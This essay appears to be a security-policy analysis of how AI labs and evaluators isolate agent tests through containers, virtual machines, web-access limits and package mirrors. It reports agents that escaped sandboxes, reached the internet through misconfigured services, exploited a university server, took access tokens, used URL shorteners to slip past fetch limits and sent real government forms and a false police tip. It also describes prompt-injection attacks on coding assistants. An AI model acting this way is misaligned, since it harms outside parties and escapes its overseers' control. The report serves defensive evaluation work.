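One answer is to start every test that uses tools from strong isolation, so that a wrong label does less damage. OpenAI's rules used to vary by job. Some jobs were supposed to run without internet or tools, while others had limited browsing or package installation. On 20 July, the company set most of these distinctions aside and required every job on its research container platform to run in a micro virtual machine, a small virtual machine built to isolate a single job. At first it also denied all of these jobs outbound network access. It cut off the package mirror, which it later removed from the platform, and blocked ExploitGym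 from running. Even lower-risk cybersecurity tests were not automatically allowed to resume.

After those emergency measures, OpenAI began to build an architecture with a higher baseline of protection for all research and extra protection for high-risk work. Under the baseline, outbound traffic may go only to a tightly controlled set of destinations, independent firewalls enforce the limits, and further controls are meant to stop a job from changing its own network boundary. High-risk or untrusted code must also run in a virtual machine behind two separate layers of network control, and it can get web content only from a cache. Other jobs may use the cache service, in some cases to fetch live pages, if OpenAI approves them individually.

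Somebody at OpenAI still has to decide which jobs are high-risk. Under the baseline, a mislabelled test would miss some of the extra layers but keep the ordinary restrictions on where its traffic can go, so a mistake no longer gives an agent unrestricted internet access.

But the baseline can fail. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that on 20 September a model in training reached the web through a misconfigured DNS server, a machine that translates site names into network addresses. OpenAI suspended its main training for almost two weeks, then resumed it without live internet access. It had kept a few connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI set its own agents to attack these services, they found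 vulnerabilities in almost every one. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that some agents escaped from the virtual machines.

A security flaw in the standard virtual machine affects every test that uses it, so uniform protection still requires specialists. They would review the platform thoroughly, attack it, and repeat this whenever it changed or a much stronger model arrived. Teams could then test on the standard platform without a separate review, but would have to request one if they wanted an extra connection. For an organisation that runs hundreds of tests, this seems a better use of scarce specialists than having them read hundreds of forms.

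### The cost in speed and realism

Tighter security has slowed research, at least for a time. The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests after its incident. On 1 October, it announced that most evaluation work could resume (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic paused its partners' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. As part of a wider security effort that had begun in April, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and halted most new features. A major OpenAI training run was still suspended in August, according to Mint's *When AI goes rogue*.

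These burdens come mostly from stopping work and rebuilding, so they are a poor guide to the burden of strong isolation once it is in place. Many could equally be blamed on the weaker arrangements that came before. Strong isolation will still cause delays when teams have to wait for exceptions, and somebody will have to maintain local copies of outside services. OpenAI built an "offline world" of stored web pages so that its agents could practise browsing. A small evaluator would probably struggle to do the same.

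The objection about realism is more serious because isolation can change what a test measures. The AI Security Institute wanted to know what the models it tested could do for a capable attacker, who would have internet access. If a sealed network prevents an agent from downloading a tool it needs, the evaluator may underrate a dangerous model and recommend safeguards that are too weak. Isolation could then reduce accidents during testing but increase harm after release.

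How much this matters depends on what the agent needs from the internet. The AI Security Institute had opened the network so that agents could download tools, but a team can often supply the tools in advance or allow access to only a few named sites. The institute already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It is now adding them to its cyber ranges and will require teams to justify internet access. OpenAI goes further and considers live internet access unnecessary for most evaluation. Willison found the lack of any network restriction the most surprising part of the July incident.

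Open access is easier to justify when a test is meant to discover routes its designers haven't thought of, because they can't prepare a copy of a resource they didn't know the agent would want. Even then, there are intermediate steps. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA sin convertir a terceros en parte* reports a proposal by the writer Ava Callegari to start with simulated networks and copies of real services, then move to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. Agents would reach real outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of permitted destinations and human approval for some actions. Anthropic sets a broadly similar condition for its partners. Before a test of an unreleased model gets internet access, Anthropic works with the evaluator to establish whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope.

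### Rating a model that nobody has tested

Cost and realism are objections to both views. The model-based view also requires rating the model before running the test that is supposed to provide the rating.

Earlier checks may not reveal how badly a model can behave. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 later displayed. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. A previous model, Mythos Preview, had a 24-hour alignment review before wider use inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour emerged only in the monitored use that followed.

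A model's inclination to attack is particularly hard to rate, because even a hundred well-behaved runs don't prove that it never will. Its ability to attack is easier to establish, since one successful attack proves it. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it will misbehave when it has the chance.

Good results can also have more than one explanation. In October 2026, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute each published an analysis of the July incident, and both found that newer models did far less of what Mythos 5 had done. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed. XenoSpectrum reports that the institute could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised they were being tested. Good results are therefore a weaker reason to relax protection than bad results are to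 tighten it.

A related model's results don't reliably predict a new model's either. On the capture-the-flag task, an estimate of Mythos 5's rate based on Opus 4.8's would have been about half the true figure, and an estimate of Mythos 5.1's rate based on Mythos 5's would have been too high by an even larger margin.

Before testing, a team knows whether the model is unreleased, whether its filters are off, and whether anyone has already run this version in a similar environment. It can use these facts to trigger specialist review without forecasting the model's behaviour. For example, the team could send every unreleased model with reduced safeguards to specialist review, and assume that it is at least as skilled as the strongest model tested so far. Some harmless models would get more attention than they need, but the extra work should be modest if every test already has strong baseline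 protections, because reviewers would mainly examine what the test adds to the standard platform.

This rule would still let a released model with its usual safeguards skip specialist review, even if it had an administrator's key to a cloud account. To catch that case, reviewers have to know what the agent can access, starting with the machine that runs its commands.

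## Shell access and code execution: whether a container is enough

If an agent can only look up a customer, draft a reply and close a ticket, a reviewer can check each function. With a shell, the agent can start any program on the machine, chain several together, and write new ones. Nobody can list all the possible actions in advance, so the reviewer has to examine the environment: which files the agent's account can change, which other machines it can contact, and what it would gain by breaking out of it.

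Developers often restrict an agent by permitting some commands and banning others. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which draws on the experience of the company's AI Red Team, explains why this tends to fail. The agent's software can inspect a command before it starts but can't control other programs that the command launches, so an attacker can reach a banned tool through a permitted one. NVIDIA recommends that the operating system enforce the limits, because they then apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

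### Three levels of code execution

"Code execution" in a test plan may mean much less than shell access. A restricted interpreter runs short programs using only the operations its designers included, so an agent might be able to sort a table but not open a file. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) treats this as a separate class of isolation, in which the boundary is inside the programming language's software. The reviewer still has a list of allowed operations to check, but a bug in the interpreter could let the agent do things that are not on it.

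Many Python tools run arbitrary code, and their names don't reveal this. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe their IBM Research team's attack on a platform where users built chatbots from ready-made tools. The platform's Python interpreter ran unrestricted code on the host company's servers. When the testers asked for a program that would give them remote control, the model generated a warning that the code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it. The platform also had a debugging screen that ran users' code without involving the model, so training the model to refuse such requests more reliably would not have stopped attackers from running code.

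With administrator rights, often called root, an agent can also install system software, read every user's files and change the settings that restrict other accounts. Docker gives coding agents these rights inside small virtual machines, each with its own kernel. Root is more dangerous in an ordinary container, where its requests go to the host's kernel. The "strict" setting in METR's *Isolation Levels* limits the danger by leaving root only six of its special powers, such as changing who owns a file. A capable model may obtain root even if it isn't given it, so reviewers should probably plan for that.

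### What each kind of isolation shares with the host

Programs open files, send data and so on by making requests to the kernel, known as system calls. In an ordinary container, these calls go straight to the host's kernel, which every other container on that machine also uses. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a paper on a sandbox for agents, points out that a kernel bug affecting one container therefore affects them all. An agent that exploits such a bug could take over the host and any other tests running there.

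A hardened container puts a layer between the agent and the host's kernel. The best-known example, gVisor, is a program that handles the agent's system calls itself. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, it never passes a call straight through, so an exploit written for the host's kernel would run against different code. But gVisor still makes a small set of its own system calls to the host. An attacker could try to take over gVisor and then look for a second flaw in the host kernel code that handles those calls.

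MicroVMs are small virtual machines, each with its own stripped-down kernel and only a few simulated devices. An agent that takes over this kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To get out, it would have to find a flaw in the monitor, the software on the host that runs the virtual machine. A full virtual machine has the same kind of boundary, but with a complete operating system and usually more simulated devices. It can imitate a real office computer more closely, but it also has more code that might contain a flaw.

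The table includes approximate start-up times for three of these methods, taken from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026). Of the three, Wang and Zheng benchmarked only Docker's themselves.

| Method | What it shares with the host | What a flaw could expose | Start-up | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container (Docker) | The kernel | The host and everything on it | 300 ms | Little extra effort, since many tests already use one |
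| Hardened container (gVisor) | The kernel, through an intermediary that makes limited requests | The intermediary, then the host if a second flaw exists | 200 ms | Slower file access, and trouble with some build tools |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | The hardware and the monitor | The private kernel, then the host if the monitor also fails | 100 ms | Hardware support for virtualisation, and often no graphics processor |
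| Full virtual machine | The hardware and the monitor, usually with more simulated devices | The private kernel, then the host if the monitor also fails | Usually longer | A whole operating system to install, store and update |

Start-up time matters to Wang and Zheng because a coding agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, each in a new sandbox. An evaluation more often uses one sandbox for each whole attempt at a task, so a start-up delay of 300 milliseconds would add only five minutes of machine time to 1,000 attempts.

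The delay while the agent works also seems tolerable. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare system in which gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Reading files took 20 to 40 percent longer without noticeably slowing the agents. But one of METR's microVM settings would slow a test that compiles a lot of software. On half a processor, it started about 35 programs a second, compared with about 410 on a setting that doesn't wait to record each start.

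The effort of moving to stronger isolation is a better reason to stay with containers. The AI Security Institute's plugins for full virtual machines don't accept standard Docker configuration files, so a team may have to rebuild an environment that already works. METR can't give a graphics processor to any of its hardened sandboxes. Any part of a test that needs one must run in an ordinary container, and METR advises compensating with measures such as no internet access, closer monitoring, or a dedicated machine. Inconvenience may also lead people to skip protection. Fewer than 40 percent of the 68 coding-agent users in an informal survey by Prasakis ran their agents in a sandbox, though these users came largely from Prasakis's own professional and university circles.

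Experts disagree about how much protection a virtual machine adds. NVIDIA considers gVisor better than a fully shared kernel but potentially weaker than full virtualisation. gVisor's developers argue that a virtual machine is only as secure as the host software supporting it, which can be more complex than the system calls it replaces. This is a fair reason to ask which devices a virtual machine simulates before trusting it, even though the developers have a product to defend. Wang and Zheng have the opposite incentive to NVIDIA's, since their own tool relies on the shared kernel, but they concede that a microVM is the right choice for hostile code on a machine that several parties share. I expect few security engineers would dispute that.

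A container's settings matter as well as its type. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that advanced models can reliably escape from containers with common misconfigurations when prompted to do so.

### Why the harness stays outside

All four methods protect only what is outside the sandbox, so the AI Security Institute keeps Inspect outside it. This also lets testers change the agent's environment without rebuilding the rest of the test. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* gives a longer list of things to keep outside, including login details, audit logs, human review and the records needed to recover an interrupted run. If the logs were inside, an agent with root access could delete the record of its actions.

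The scoring program and any hidden solutions need similar protection, because an agent that can edit the scoring program can give itself full marks. METR recommends putting both in a separate container that has no network access but that the harness can still reach. METR also refuses to run Inspect's unsandboxed "local" option, which would give the agent access to the harness's credentials and files.

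### Damage without an escape

Eykholt and colleagues also attacked a coding assistant that worked on GitHub issues, the bug reports and requests that users post on a software project's page. When a maintainer tagged an issue, the assistant copied the project's code, looked for the cause and suggested a fix. It could run shell commands, but only from an approved list. The researchers tested an isolated copy of the service in 2025 and could read its source code. They wanted to find out what an outsider could do with only permission to post an issue.

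Acting as the outsider, the testers used an issue's formatting to hide instructions that the assistant would read but the maintainer would not see. Some approved commands had little-known features that could start other programs, so the testers could run whatever they liked. They took control of the container by connecting it to their own server. From there they could reach internal cloud storage, which held copies of other projects that used the assistant.

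The company's monitoring didn't flag the activity because it came from a trusted internal service. The developers had assumed that cloud infrastructure that safely hosted ordinary applications would also be safe for an agent. They had also treated the maintainer's tag as consent to anything the assistant did.

Two products are too few to show how common such weaknesses are, and Eykholt and colleagues give no success rates. A much larger scan, *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), suggests that the weaknesses are not confined to one company. It examined 13,392 automated GitHub workflows that use agents and confirmed 496 exploitable flaws.

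The attack on the assistant is weaker evidence for using virtual machines than it may appear, because the testers describe no kernel exploit. They could have done much the same damage in a virtual machine with the same open network and storage access.

An agent can also destroy data with no attacker present. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, reported on X that a coding agent from Replit, an app-building service, had deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives. He had told the agent to make no changes without his permission. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Separating them is the relevant remedy because the agent already had write access to the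 live database and didn't need to escape from anything to delete it.

### The controls NVIDIA treats as mandatory

NVIDIA's guidance puts these everyday routes ahead of kernel flaws. Its AI Red Team considers three controls mandatory:

- Block network connections except to known, trusted destinations. Otherwise an attacker who has misled the agent can use it to send out source code and keys, or to open a channel for controlling the machine.
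- Block writes outside the agent's working folder. Some files elsewhere run automatically, such as the settings a shell loads when it opens, so a change to one of them can execute an attacker's code later and outside the sandbox.
- Block the agent from changing its own configuration files, wherever they are. These files may contain commands that run outside the sandbox, or instructions that influence every later session. NVIDIA would not let a user approve an exception, and would require the user to edit the file by hand.

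The first control would have stopped the IBM testers from connecting the container to their server. It might not have protected the stored projects, because the assistant could still post public comments on GitHub. None of the three controls would have protected Lemkin's database.

The ban on configuration changes also has a gap, because someone else may supply the configuration file. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven attacks on agents from four providers in real GitHub workflows. In the most serious attacks, an outsider proposed a code change that included a configuration file, and the agent loaded the file as trusted instructions before reviewing the change. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one severe attack.

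Isbarov and colleagues also compared live tests with three simulated benchmarks. Of 69 possible attack routes, 14 worked in the real workflows. The best simulation missed 10 of those 14, and the other two missed them all, partly because their imitation shells lacked details such as a credential stored in a settings file. Reviewers should therefore try out the environment the test will use, since a simplified copy may lack the file that makes an attack possible.

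NVIDIA lists a separate kernel as a recommended control, not a mandatory one. Its guidance is mainly about agents that an attacker has misled with planted instructions, and simple attacks of that kind rarely need a kernel flaw. But an evaluator may be testing a model that can find such a flaw unaided, with the model's safeguards off and a task that rewards breaking into things. I think a separate kernel should be mandatory for that evaluator.

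### When a container suffices

An ordinary container is enough when an escape is unlikely and would gain the agent little. An example is a released model, with its usual safeguards, solving programming exercises. The container has no network access, credentials or special privileges, and it runs on a patched machine that holds nothing else of value. Once specialists have approved that configuration, teams could reuse it unchanged.

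The case for a virtual machine is strong if the model is unreleased and has reduced safeguards, if the task involves attacking computers, or if the host also runs other people's work. OpenAI now requires a virtual machine for every job on its research container platform. A virtual machine is also a good choice when the agent must create containers during the test, because a common shortcut is to give the agent access to the host's Docker control channel, which it could use to take over the host. According to a University of Cambridge guide, an agent in one of Docker's microVMs gets a private copy of Docker and can't see or control the host's.

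A dedicated machine can sometimes do the same job. Cloud providers usually rent out virtual machines, so a container on a rented machine already has a second boundary around it. If the machine runs only one test and is then deleted, an agent that escaped the container would find no other team's work there, though it might still find a credential or unrestricted network access.

Because those routes remain, using a virtual machine shouldn't exempt a test from specialist review. I would require review whenever an agent with a shell has an outside connection, a credential or a link to shared storage, whichever kind of sandbox it uses. A test in a sealed virtual machine built from a template that specialists have approved could go ahead without review, unless the model is much stronger than those the specialists had in mind.

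Reviewers also need to confirm which isolation boundary a test uses. On installations where METR's strict setting normally uses microVMs, a sandbox with an attached storage volume runs under gVisor instead. The test plan would still list the setting as "strict", so the reviewer would have to read the run's log to see which boundary was used.

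## Web access: whether a browsing agent counts as read-only

Many browsing agents have no shell. A team might give one a search tool and a page reader, ask it when a bridge opened, and let it write only its answer. This agent has no files to delete and no credentials to misuse, and it opens only public pages. A specialist who inspected its sandbox might find almost nothing running there, because search tools often run on the model provider's servers.

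Light review would also save a lot of work. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports Anthropic as saying that the public web-search benchmarks developers use to compare models run on the live internet by default. If an organisation sent every one of these runs to a specialist, it would soon have a long queue.

All this assumes that reading a page leaves everything outside the test as it was.

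### Why a web request is also a message

To read a page, the agent's software has to send the page's address to the computer that hosts it. The address can carry text, so an agent that can open any address can send a message to any site. This is how data can get out in Willison's lethal trifecta.

*The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) demonstrated this on Anthropic's everyday chat assistant, without code execution or experimental settings. The assistant keeps a summary of each user's past conversations and can search through them. Its page reader was designed to be read-only, but it sent Paul's full name, employer and answers to security questions to a server standing in for an attacker's, while the conversation on screen looked harmless.

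Anthropic had tried to prevent this. Its page reader could open only addresses that the user had entered or that Anthropic's own search tool had returned, so an attacker couldn't simply tell the model to add private data to the end of an address (Willison, 2026). Paul found a flaw in that design. A ban on addresses that the model makes up is still worth having, and Willison (2025) considered it the page reader's strongest restriction against common leaks. But whoever runs a server still learns something from which of its permitted links an agent follows. In documentation that Willison quotes, Anthropic warns of a remaining risk and recommends the page reader only for trusted environments or non-sensitive data.

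An evaluator can usually deal with leaks easily, because a research test rarely needs private data. The agent looking up the bridge might reveal the test question, or perhaps that an unreleased model exists, but neither seems a strong reason to call in a specialist.

The tester has less control over what the request does on the site that receives it. On some sites, opening a link is enough to confirm an order or cancel a subscription. By convention, a request to read a page shouldn't change anything on the site, but the site's owner decides how its software responds, and the tester can't check this for every site an agent might visit.

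### How fetching differs from driving a browser

A fetch tool requests one address and returns the page's contents, usually as text. It normally doesn't press buttons, run the page's scripts (small programs that a site sends to its visitors) or stay logged in between requests. If a page shows its figures only after a visitor clicks a tab, the agent may never receive them.

An agent that drives a live browser can click tabs, sign in, accept a site's terms, upload files and submit forms, and the site may treat each of these as the act of a person. The browser also contacts servers the agent didn't choose, because a page's scripts can send their own requests. A test plan that lists only "web access" could mean a live browser or a more limited form of access.

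The distinction between fetch tools and live browsers is useful, but a disclosure by Anthropic in October 2026 suggests that sending every live browser to a specialist and giving fetch tools only a light check would miss some problems.

### What Claude did on real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action that the company hadn't intended. Some involved the websites of US federal, state and local government agencies.

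- Claude ran commands on an outside server. Claude Mythos Preview was working on a scientific analysis when a university's public tool returned an error. The model found a basic flaw in the site's software, used it to run commands on the university's server, and completed the calculation there.
- Claude submitted sensitive forms. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes an unreleased research model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to open, or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real agency's site and submitted the real form. This happened several times in the same evaluation.
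- Claude reached data that a token or a fee was supposed to protect. One test asked Mythos 5 to work out where a photograph was taken. The model took access tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map and queried the map's server directly.
- Claude used URL shorteners, which replace a long web address with a short one, to get round limits in its fetch tool. Anthropic restricts the length of addresses in some of its tools to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks.

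Search Engine Journal reports that testers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. In another case, a company researcher was using Mythos 5 for internal work when the model queried a state agency's database without paying, using a token that the agency's public dashboard gives to every visitor. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* adds that Mythos 5 got past one site's data-use terms by having an application on the site accept them.

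These were mostly ordinary tasks, and nobody had asked the model with the photograph to attack anything. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Anthropic's review began in July with cybersecurity tests where internet access was meant to be off. Anthropic later extended the review to tests that deliberately allow access so Claude can work on realistic tasks. It describes most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish the task as given, and notes that many cases began with an unclear or impossible task.

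A rule that sent only live browsers to specialist review would probably have caught the form submissions, but it is less likely to have caught the rest. Mint reports that in the photograph test, the model's ability to click through web pages was already restricted, and the model got the map data by sending requests to the server instead. The URL shorteners are an even clearer example, because Claude used them to loosen the restrictions on a fetch tool. Creating a short link also adds a record to someone else's service. Rijo reports that the operator of one such service, da.gd, contacted Anthropic.

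### The false police tip

In the best-known case, a test had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model submitted a tip through the site's form. It claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. It left the optional name and contact fields blank.

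The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that, by Anthropic's account, the instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or making "destructive" submissions, but did not ban forms in general. Whoever wrote them seems to have been thinking of harm to an account holder or a shopper. A false witness statement doesn't clearly fit any of these categories except perhaps "destructive", and the model evidently didn't read that word so broadly. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone.

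The police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that the company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. The department called the delay "unacceptable". According to Fox 29's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*, Anthropic told the police it had stopped the automated testing responsible and set up new mechanisms for future tests.

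A better list of prohibitions might have prevented this tip. It wouldn't have stopped the same model from submitting the form by mistake, because the instruction was clear and the model misjudged which page was the last. To prevent both, the harness would have to block form submissions, or the network would have to block the sites.

### How serious the October cases were

Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September. It knows of no case that involved customer data or its own internal systems. Its assessment seems fair as a description of the results, since the university's server did a calculation, some agencies received forms they didn't need, and most of the data was public.

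The White House judged the incidents more harshly. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* quotes a statement calling them "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Officials also said that AI companies must now notify affected parties. "Fraudulent" implies an intention that Anthropic's account of the police tip doesn't support, but "unauthorised" is hard to dispute for commands run through a software flaw.

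Nobody outside Anthropic can work out how common these actions are because, as Rijo points out, the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it had reviewed, and it was still searching. ITmedia reports that Anthropic runs its test tasks hundreds to thousands of times, partly to find rare behaviour, so even a very low rate could produce several incidents. The outcome of the police tip also depended on a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control, and with a different filter a detective might have spent a day investigating it.

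The low severity is a good argument for reviewing a research test less heavily than a hacking test. But the agents changed things on other people's systems, so they were not read-only.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. It had previously cut off access only for cybersecurity tests and some others it considered high-risk. It also dropped some public evaluations, took others offline, and restricted what Claude can do with tools such as web fetch. According to Search Engine Journal, the company announced no change to web access in its customer products.

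New measures to detect and block these actions now run during most of Anthropic's evaluations and internal agent use. When Anthropic tested them, they blocked every reported case. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the company already knew what those cases looked like. A monitor can also be designed to detect the wrong thing. For example, Anthropic had earlier built a classifier that stops an action when a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. In a web research test, internet access is expected, so it wouldn't trigger the classifier.

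Training may also help. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is extending its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use, and is fixing or removing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions. Anthropic doubts training alone will be enough.

### Whether good behaviour in chat carries over

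A web agent may need review even if its underlying model reliably refuses harmful requests in conversation. In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared web agents with standalone language models and found the agents more vulnerable, even though both were built on the same safety-trained models. They attribute the gap to several differences between the two set-ups. They examined the agent component by component because, they argue, a simple success rate hides much of what is happening.

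One plausible explanation is that a harmful task is harder for a model to recognize when it is carried out as a series of clicks. A model that has learned to refuse to write a threatening letter may still fill in a form box by box without checking what the whole form is for.

Anthropic later found something similar in its own models. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to harmful misuse in certain computer-use settings, and that they sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. This finding covers only computer use, so it loosely supports the comparison by Chiang and colleagues.

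Both results bear more on misuse than on the October cases. The Maryland comparison concerned hostile users, whereas the model that submitted the police tip had no hostile user and no harmful request to refuse. The comparison also dates from February 2025, so the size of any gap it measured is a poor guide to current models. It still seems unwise to count a good refusal score from chat tests in favour of lighter review for a browsing agent, at least until someone repeats the test with the browser attached.

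### Four ways to give an agent the web

A team can test an agent on web pages without giving it access to the whole internet. The table compares four arrangements, with a suggested level of review for each.

| Arrangement | What can reach outside sites | What the test loses | Review before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded pages | Nothing, if the store is closed | Pages nobody saved, recent news, working forms | One check that the store never fetches a missing page live |
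| Allowlist of named sites | Requests to those sites | Most of the web | A specialist looks at what each site lets a visitor do |
| Filtered fetch tool | Page requests to most sites | Sites that refuse the tool, and pages that need a click | A specialist approves the tool, and again after a change to the filter or a much stronger model |
| Live browser | Almost anything a visitor can do | Very little | Specialist review of each new test design |

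Recorded pages are the safest of the four, and they make for a better experiment because every model reads the same material. They work well for a question with a settled answer, like the one about the bridge, but much less well for open-ended research, where nobody can predict which pages an agent will request. A reviewer should also ask whether the store fetches missing pages from the live site, as some do, because the test would then be online.

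A more serious worry about recorded pages is that the model will notice them and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* observes that as models improve, they get better at spotting synthetic data and inconsistent tool responses, so an environment that fooled one generation may not fool the next. To see how much difference this makes, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, gave agents long tasks containing a warning, restriction or obstacle and compared the agents' decisions with similar ones in real use. All six models did worse in the tests than in production.

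Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did. The correct purpose and an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. They didn't test recorded web pages, so the result applies here only by analogy. It does suggest that an artificial web distorts results most when it leads the model to guess the purpose of the test wrongly, and that a wrong guess may make the model look worse than it is. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the tests remain useful for comparing models.

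An agent that reads the live web through a filter also sees less of it than one might expect. In *The limits of Claude's web access*, Saxton (2026) describes spending two days in September trying to get Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read various sites. Anthropic's blocklist stopped requests to Reddit and the BBC before they were sent. CNN's server refused Claude's request but returned a normal page to an ordinary one, and Booking.com returned a blank page. These were small, informal tests of one product, but a team that rejects recorded pages as unrealistic should still check how many sites its fetch tool can open.

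A filtered fetch tool has two other weaknesses. Willison notes that the tool accepts any address in a user's message, and many applications paste untrusted text into those messages. A harness that puts a downloaded document into the task prompt would do the same. The filter also does little if the agent has another way to download a page. TNW's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes an agent that tried its fetch tool on a page it was supposed to summarise, then switched to a general download program and took several more steps on its own. Each step was defensible, but nobody had approved the whole sequence. A browsing agent with a networked shell should get the review that the shell requires, even if its fetch tool is filtered.

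An allowlist can permit more than its site names suggest. A site that translates or archives pages on request may let the agent indirectly reach sites that aren't on the list. Other sites, such as GitHub, let visitors post. The agent in the AI Security Institute's July incident took its most worrying actions on GitHub, which many teams would allow without much thought. For each site, the reviewer needs to know whether an agent could submit anything there, and whether the test would still work if the harness blocked submissions.

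A live browser is hard to avoid when the test is about using websites, such as booking a ticket or completing a form, but much of this testing can run on copies of the sites that the team hosts itself. The reviewer should then try the test with the copy switched off, because Anthropic's research model went looking for the real government form when the copy wasn't running. Blocking the real agency's address would have stopped it without affecting the test, which never needed that site.

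## Package installation: whether a package mirror counts as a closed network

An agent may be able to reach the internet through an internal package mirror, as OpenAI's agents did in summer 2026. A test plan might rule out browsers, search tools and outside websites but still let the agent install software through such a mirror. Many teams would call that test offline because the sandbox can't connect to any public address and the mirror is one of the organisation's own machines.

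### What happens when an agent installs a package

An agent installs a package by running one command with the package's name. The installer downloads the files from a registry, usually PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, then downloads any packages the first one depends on, so one command can bring in code written by dozens of strangers.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) note in *We Have a Package for You!* that installing a Python or JavaScript package can let an attacker execute arbitrary code on the machine. According to Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, anyone with an email address can register packages on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

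Package installation adds a risk even when an agent has a shell and can already run any code it writes, because a stranger may have written the package to steal something. In a sandbox with no credentials and no outside connection, a malicious package can do little except spoil the result. If the sandbox holds a cloud key and has a route out, the package can send the key to its author.

### Four ways to supply packages

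A team can give an agent the packages it needs in four ways:

- **Packages built in beforehand.** The team installs everything while preparing the sandbox, and the agent can't fetch anything more.
- **A frozen local copy.** An internal server holds a fixed collection that the team copied on a certain date. The agent can install anything in the collection, and a request for anything else fails.
- **A mirror that fetches on demand.** If an internal server doesn't have the package, it downloads it from the public registry, keeps a copy and passes it to the agent.
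- **The public registry.** The sandbox connects to PyPI or npm directly.

People use the word "mirror" for both a frozen copy of packages and a server that fetches packages on demand, so the word is too ambiguous for a review form. A frozen copy needs no internet connection once the team has filled it, but an on-demand mirror needs one throughout the test, and the agent's requests determine what it downloads.

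Even an on-demand mirror that works perfectly leaks some information, because it sends the public registry the names of the packages it requests. Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, describes how a registry's logs of failed requests could reveal which non-existent packages people are trying to install. An agent could in principle spell out a message in the names it requests, though normally only the registry's operators would see it. Few evaluators need to worry about this. A flaw that lets the agent choose any internet address for the mirror to contact is a greater concern.

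### The warning signs at OpenAI

OpenAI's research platform gave each agent a container with tools such as a shell, Python and a package installer. The containers got packages from internal mirrors, including one that ran JFrog's Artifactory software. OpenAI used mirrors so that agents could install what they needed with less direct exposure to the outside, and because it expected mirrors to be more reliable than public registries. In ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, the mirror was meant to be the only connection to the outside. OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated" in its first public statement.

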